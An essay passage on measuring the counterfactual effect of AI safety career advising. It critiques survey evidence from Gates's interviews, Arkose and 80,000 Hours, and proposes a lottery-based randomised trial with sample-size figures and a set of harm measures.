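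Advisers need separate permission to send newsletters, since someone who agrees to one conversation hasn't asked for weekly emails. They also need permission to send messages for measuring results, such as the goal check-ins and surveys that Arkose sent after its calls. Advisers can ask for both at the end of the conversation, when the advisee has a better idea of whether they want further contact.

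A group that stops after two reminders will at least temporarily lose a few busy people who would have answered a third or fourth. But they still have the adviser's address, and someone who returns six months later because they want to is likely to get more from the conversation than someone who gave in to a fifth email. Software can now draft and send reminders with almost no effort, so organisers should set it to stop after two go unanswered.

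## Measuring what the conversations change

Organisations usually judge their one-on-ones by writing to advisees afterwards to ask how the conversation went. Most people who answer say it helped, and some say it changed their plans. These answers don't measure the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened after the conversation and what would have happened without it. An advisee who was already looking for a way into AI safety might thank an adviser for a move they would have made a few weeks later anyway.

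### Gates's interviews, five months on

Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and early March 2022 had an unusually thorough follow-up, but they are now dated. Gates used GPT-3 as an example of recent progress, and ChatGPT did not come out until that November, so a researcher asked the same questions today would start from different beliefs.

Gates found 92 of the researchers through papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The whole group had an average age of about 31 and included 87 men, and PhD students were the largest category. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and 55 accepted the argument about shutdown. These counts are generous because they include people who also rejected the same argument at another point.

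At the end of July, Gates emailed the 86 researchers in the academic study to ask permission to share their transcripts, and added two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects. Eighty-two replied.

| Question | Yes | Share of those who answered | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you change your mind during the interview? (asked at the time) | 24 of 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Did it have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 42 of 82 | 51% | 43% |
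| Did it cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 12 of 82 | 15% | 12% |

These are high figures for a single conversation of an hour or less. But Gates asked only whether the effect lasted, so the 51% is not the share of researchers whom Gates persuaded. A researcher who came away thinking that worries about AI were overblown could truthfully have answered yes. Among people who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. A "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to starting a research project.

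Fifty-five researchers also told Gates whether they would work on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems do what people intend. Thirteen were interested, with reservations. Eleven of them replied to the follow-up email, and none reported a new action. All 12 people who acted had either said no to alignment research or given no answer about it. This could be chance, since if each of the 11 had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be a 17% chance that none of them acted (0.85¹¹). Even so, interest did not predict action here, so advisers should be cautious about counting how many people sound interested at the end of a call.

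Maheen Shermohammed, who worked with Gates to analyse the interviews, disclosed several biases. Gates tended to skip the question about alignment research with people who rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, to avoid frustrating them. Gates also tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if it seemed very unlikely, which inflates the 41%. Gates asked both questions more often in later interviews. One person, who had not held the interviews, sorted most of the answers into categories without blinding, and Gates did not check all of this work. Shermohammed and Gates also compared so many variables that some of the patterns they found are probably due to chance.

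Most of these problems affect the interview answers more than the July follow-up, but the follow-up has its own weaknesses. Gates had held the conversations and was now asking whether they had worked, so a polite researcher had a reason to say yes. The follow-up also had no comparison group of similar researchers whom Gates had not interviewed, some of whom would also have changed their minds about AI between March and July.

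### Arkose's calls with professionals

Arkose, which Gates founded later, advised 311 machine-learning professionals before it closed. The calls lasted between 10 and 79 minutes, with an average of 37, and 96% of people had only one. About 2.3% of the people it invited responded.

The response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates as director. Arkose thought this was partly because it had started with the researchers it expected to be most interested, and partly because Brook worked British hours, which suited Americans less well. If the first explanation is right, later calls may achieve less than the early ones did.

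Arkose's main result was that 78% of professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but it noted in a footnote that only 52% had given feedback. About 162 of the 311 professionals it called therefore answered, and about 126 of those said yes. The survey shows only that between 41% and 88% of the whole group would say yes, depending on how the people who didn't answer would have responded.

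Most of the reported effects were small. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* covers the first 161 calls, and 86 people said how much they thought the call would change their involvement. The last column below includes the people who didn't answer.

| Expected effect | People | Share of the 86 who answered | Share of all 161 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 53 | 61.6% | 33% |
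| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 12 | 13.9% | 7% |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3 | 3.5% | 2% |
| No acceleration reported | 18 | 21% | 11% |
| No answer | 75 | – | 47% |

People filled in this form straight after the call, so their answers were predictions. Arkose had much less evidence about what they went on to do. After 223 calls, it had 12 responses to its six-month follow-up form. Five of these people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These results are encouraging, but the 12 could easily have been the keenest of the group. When a reader later asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications, it cited data privacy and shared only a graph of its six-month results.

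Some evidence falls between what people predict they will do and what they actually do. For example, 114 people, a little over a third of everyone Arkose called, set goals and agreed to a check-in. Arkose also asked 14 people about introductions to experts. Six weeks after the introduction, nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine described the connection as valuable or extremely valuable.

Among people who gave feedback, 76% of those who spoke to Brook reported an acceleration, compared with 79% of those who spoke to Gates. This suggests that the results did not depend on one unusually persuasive adviser. But the figures would also be similar if most people give a favourable answer to be polite, whoever calls them.

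Arkose forecast a cost of about $1,000 a call, based on a budget of $300,000 and at least 300 calls in a year. Its past costs look higher. Arkose had received $693,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund since mid-2023, and if it spent all of that, the cost was about $2,200 for each professional, including the website and setup. Each reported acceleration would then have cost about $5,500, or about $2,400 at the forecast price. Either could be good value if a professor really does start useful safety research two months sooner, but not if the professor only said so to be polite.

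In its appeal for $200,000, Arkose said several funders had told it that it was close to their bar but did not meet it. They gave little feedback, so Arkose could only guess at their reasons. One guess was the risk that poor outreach would put senior researchers off the field. Arkose's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether its calls worked. Arkose acknowledged that some people had found a call actively unhelpful. It believed such cases were rare but did not publish a number.

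### What 80,000 Hours measures

80,000 Hours asks people to rate the usefulness of their calls from 1 to 7. In its 2025 review, it reported yearly averages between 5.88 and 6.03 for 2020 to 2024. The number of calls more than quadrupled over the same period, so the organisation seems to have hired new advisers without lowering the quality of its calls. These ratings are less informative about what people do next.

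The best-known figure is that 76% of advisees changed their plans to something higher impact. On its advising page in late 2025, 80,000 Hours attributed this to "the thousands of people we've advised". It has since rewritten the page but kept the 76%, along with the 95% who would recommend the service, so both figures may come from a survey that it has not repeated. Neither version of the page includes the survey's date or the number of people who answered, so outsiders cannot correct for non-response, as they can with Arkose. At least 61% of all advisees reported a change if 80% of them answered, but the minimum falls to 23% if only 30% did.

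People also change their plans more easily than their jobs. High Impact Professionals recently removed a few career transitions from its results because they had never happened. It deserves credit for checking, and other services would probably find similar cases if they checked too.

80,000 Hours came closer to measuring a counterfactual effect in its 2022 user survey, which covered its website, podcast and other programmes as well as advising. According to its later summary, 1,021 of 2,138 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff then looked for people who had started a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. They found 266 such cases, and judged 19 of them the most impressive and 69 moderately impressive.

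This is a better measure than the 76%, because it counts things people did and takes into account what they would have done otherwise. But 30% is a low threshold, since someone who gives that answer thinks they would probably have made the move anyway. If all 266 people had answered exactly 30%, 80,000 Hours would have caused only about 80 of the moves. Respondents also credited the website more often than anything else, so advising accounts for only part of the total.

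The 266 are about 12% of respondents, but the share of all users who change career is lower. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey through its newsletter, podcast and adverts, and emailed all its advisees and some rejected applicants. It also emailed people whom staff had already recorded as successes, and team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had helped. This is a sensible way to find as many successes as possible, but it overrepresents them among respondents.

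80,000 Hours has relied on open surveys from early on. 80,000 Hours (2014) analysed 206 responses to a survey advertised on social media, on its blog and by email. Sixty-three people said that the organisation had significantly changed their career plans, and about a third of the changes came only from reading online content. The survey was useful for learning how people change their plans, but it was biased towards people who liked the organisation enough to reply.

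80,000 Hours has also tried to estimate how much good each change did, in units called "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years". Staff based these estimates largely on case studies, many of which involved asking people directly about their careers. The work took hundreds of hours, and different staff often scored the same case differently. An outside researcher objected that the result depends mostly on how valuable the assessor thinks the new career is, so a sceptic about AI risk could estimate the value of a change at zero or below. 80,000 Hours agreed that the estimates were very rough and said it didn't put much weight on them.

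The most detailed follow-up covers the most successful cases. In *How do you decide who to advise?*, an 80,000 Hours staff member explained that the organisation keeps in touch for years with the people whose careers it seems to have affected most. It can't do this for everyone, since its impact survey gets more than 1,000 responses a year. As a result, it probably knows much more about its greatest successes than about what became of a typical advisee.

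Supporters of one-on-ones sometimes point to the EA Survey, a regular survey of people in the effective altruism movement. In its review, 80,000 Hours reports that 34% of respondents in 2024 named the organization among the biggest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections. In 2022, respondents could choose up to three influences, and 41% chose personal contact, 31% 80,000 Hours and 20% local groups.

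These results fit the idea that talking to people matters, but they provide little evidence about planned conversations. "Personal contact" includes friends and colleagues, and the figure for 80,000 Hours includes people who have only listened to its podcast. The survey also misses anyone a bad conversation drove away, because it reaches people who are still involved in EA.

### What would have happened anyway

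Suppose an organisation advises 100 people, of whom 20 would have moved into AI safety within a year without any help. The calls lead six others to move, but put off three of the 20. The organisation then sees 23 people move, although its calls have raised the total by only three. If it surveys them, many of the 17 who were going to move anyway will say that the call helped.

These numbers are invented, but real career services have this problem because they attract people who are already thinking about a change. 80,000 Hours also gives priority to applicants who could make a big difference soon, and many of them would do well without the call. Comparing advisees with rejected applicants would not solve this, because the organisation chose the advisees for looking more promising.

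Advisees can't easily correct for it either. To say that a call saved them two months, they have to guess what they would have done without it. Gratitude may lead them to exaggerate, especially if the adviser's organisation is asking and they hope for another introduction. But someone who hears about a field in a call and joins it two years later, after reading more, may have forgotten where the idea came from. Self-reports could therefore be too low in some cases, and nobody can tell by how much without a comparison.

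A higher response rate helps with only part of the problem. Gates heard back from 95% of the people emailed but still could not tell what they would have believed in July without the interview.

80,000 Hours can measure its effect more easily when it suggests candidates to employers, because an employer can check whether it already knew of the candidate. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search seemed to make a difference. It still warns that firmly establishing what would have happened otherwise is difficult.

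### A randomised study of career calls

*Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a controlled test of career calls by Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection. The organisation randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants to invite to a one-hour call, and 62 of them had the call. The other 66 got an email apologising that the organisation couldn't offer them one. The calls were similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours and local EA groups.

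Six months after they applied, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of change. The people invited to a call did better on most measures. However, their attitudes hardly differed from the control group's, and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant. The organisation called this tentative evidence that the calls helped.

Even that may be too confident, because more people in the control group failed to complete the second survey, so the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The control group would look better than it should if the most disappointed applicants had stopped answering, for instance, or worse if people who had found a job elsewhere had. The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed the data by other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. One commenter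 who had discussed the study with the team praised it but was not sure that the calls had any effect.

Animal Advocacy Careers also looked at applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This avoids two problems with surveys: some people don't respond, and others give the answers they think are wanted. These results also looked promising, although judging the jobs was subjective and a year is a short time to change careers.

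The trial was also small, with about 67 people in each group. It could reliably have detected a rise in career moves from 10% to nearly 30%, but would probably have missed a rise to 15%, so a non-significant result does not rule out a useful effect.

Compared with a nine-week online course evaluated in a parallel study, the calls seemed slightly better for each participant but took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant. The organisation guessed that the course was slightly better value overall, though the comparison is weak because the two services attracted different people. An AI safety group should still compare calls with whatever else it could offer, and not just with offering nothing. Motivational interviewing, for example, had a much smaller advantage over other treatments than over a leaflet or a waiting list.

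Applying the results directly to AI safety would be unwise, because the applicants already wanted to help animals and many knew EA well. A machine-learning researcher who answers a cold email is in a very different position. The study is most useful for showing that a small career service can run a randomised trial, and what can go wrong.

### A lottery for borderline applicants

80,000 Hours could run a stronger trial because it turns away far more people than it advises. Staff would first accept the applicants they most want to speak to and decline those they clearly can't help. They would then choose at random which of the remaining borderline applicants to advise, and follow all of the borderline applicants for at least 18 months, whether or not they were advised.

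Choosing people at random sounds harsh, but it may not be much more arbitrary than the present system. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that its decision can depend on whether an adviser happens to know of a suitable role or introduction at the time, and that it may make mistakes. Near the borderline, a lottery replaces one kind of luck with another and produces useful evidence. It would be unfair only if the organisation hid it. The application form could say:

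> We can't speak to everyone we might be able to help. If your application is borderline, we may choose by lottery, and we'd like to ask about your career in 6 and 18 months whether or not you get a call. If you'd rather not take part, our staff will decide in the usual way.

Before the first random draw for calls, the organisation should publish its definition of a career move. A reasonable definition would be starting a paid job, funded fellowship or degree that is mainly about AI safety and takes up at least half the person's working time. Someone outside the organisation who doesn't know who had a call should collect the survey answers and check public career profiles. Paying both groups the same amount for each survey would reduce dropout.

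The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10% of borderline applicants would move into AI safety without a call and 20% would move with one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Smaller effects require far more people:

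| Move without a call | Move with a call | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |

A few people will win a place and not turn up. The analysis should still count them in the group that won, because leaving them out would remove the less motivated people from one group only. If 9% miss their call, as in the animal advocacy study, the organisation would need about 230 people in each group instead of 200. Some people in the other group will get advice elsewhere, which also makes the effect harder to detect.

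At about 100 calls a month, 80,000 Hours could complete 200 calls for a randomised trial in ten months by assigning a fifth of its places by lottery. Arkose held 311 calls in a year and a half, so 200 would have taken it about a year. It would have had to randomise among people who had already asked for a call, because too few people respond to invitations. If 1% of researchers would move into AI safety anyway, and a call raised that chance by ten percentage points for the 2.3% who responded, a trial that randomised invitations would need over 30,000 researchers in each group.

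The lottery would measure the effect only on borderline applicants, who may gain more than the strongest ones because they have fewer contacts, or less because employers are less likely to hire them. Lottery winners and losers could both use the organisation's website and chatbot, so the trial would show only what a human adviser adds to those. It would not show what the field gains. If an advisee won a fellowship place that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, the trial would record a career move even though AI safety had gained no researchers.

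### Counting harm as well as success

If the trial counted only moves into AI safety, bad advice would sometimes count as a success. Sam took a job with the malaria team after talking to Ana, and that may well have been the right choice. An adviser who talks an unsuitable applicant out of leaving a good job has also helped. The surveys should therefore measure how satisfied everyone is with their decision, whatever it was, and any harm in both groups.

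| Possible harm | What to ask or check in both groups |
|---|---|
| Regret | Would you make the same career decision again? |
| Losing interest in AI safety | Have you stopped considering the field, and why? |
| Financial loss | How have your income and debts changed? Have you left a degree unfinished? |
| Demoralisation | How many applications have you made, and how do you feel about your prospects? |
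| Leaving more useful work | What did you give up, and did anyone take it over? |

Losing interest isn't always a harm. Someone who learns that the work wouldn't suit them has saved time, but someone who leaves because an adviser was arrogant has lost a career option and may warn their friends. A count of people who lost interest could include both, so the survey has to ask for reasons. It should also ask people who had a call about pressure, such as whether they felt able to disagree with the adviser.

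Existing surveys suggest some harms to look for. In the 2022 user survey, 26 people, or 1%, said that 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact, often mentioning demoralisation or a poorly suited career choice. 80,000 Hours concluded that harm was much rarer than benefit but acknowledged that selection effects made the numbers unreliable. People who felt harmed were probably less likely to be reading its newsletter.

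Even a good trial could miss rare harms. If a call seriously harmed one person in 100, there would be a 13% chance of finding no cases among 200 advisees. To estimate such a risk, organisations would need to ask the same questions and combine their results. They should also write to people again after three years, because someone who has just changed career may still be enthusiastic, and someone who left a PhD may not regret it until they apply for a job that requires one.

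A student group can't run a trial like this. At 30 conversations a year, Ana's group would take nearly seven years to hold 200. But it can publish accurate counts of how many people it invited, how many came and how many later answered a follow-up question. With each person's permission, Ana could write once after six months to ask, "Did you do anything differently because we talked, and do you wish you hadn't?" Someone other than Ana should read the answers first, since people may find it easier to be frank with someone who hasn't done them a favor.
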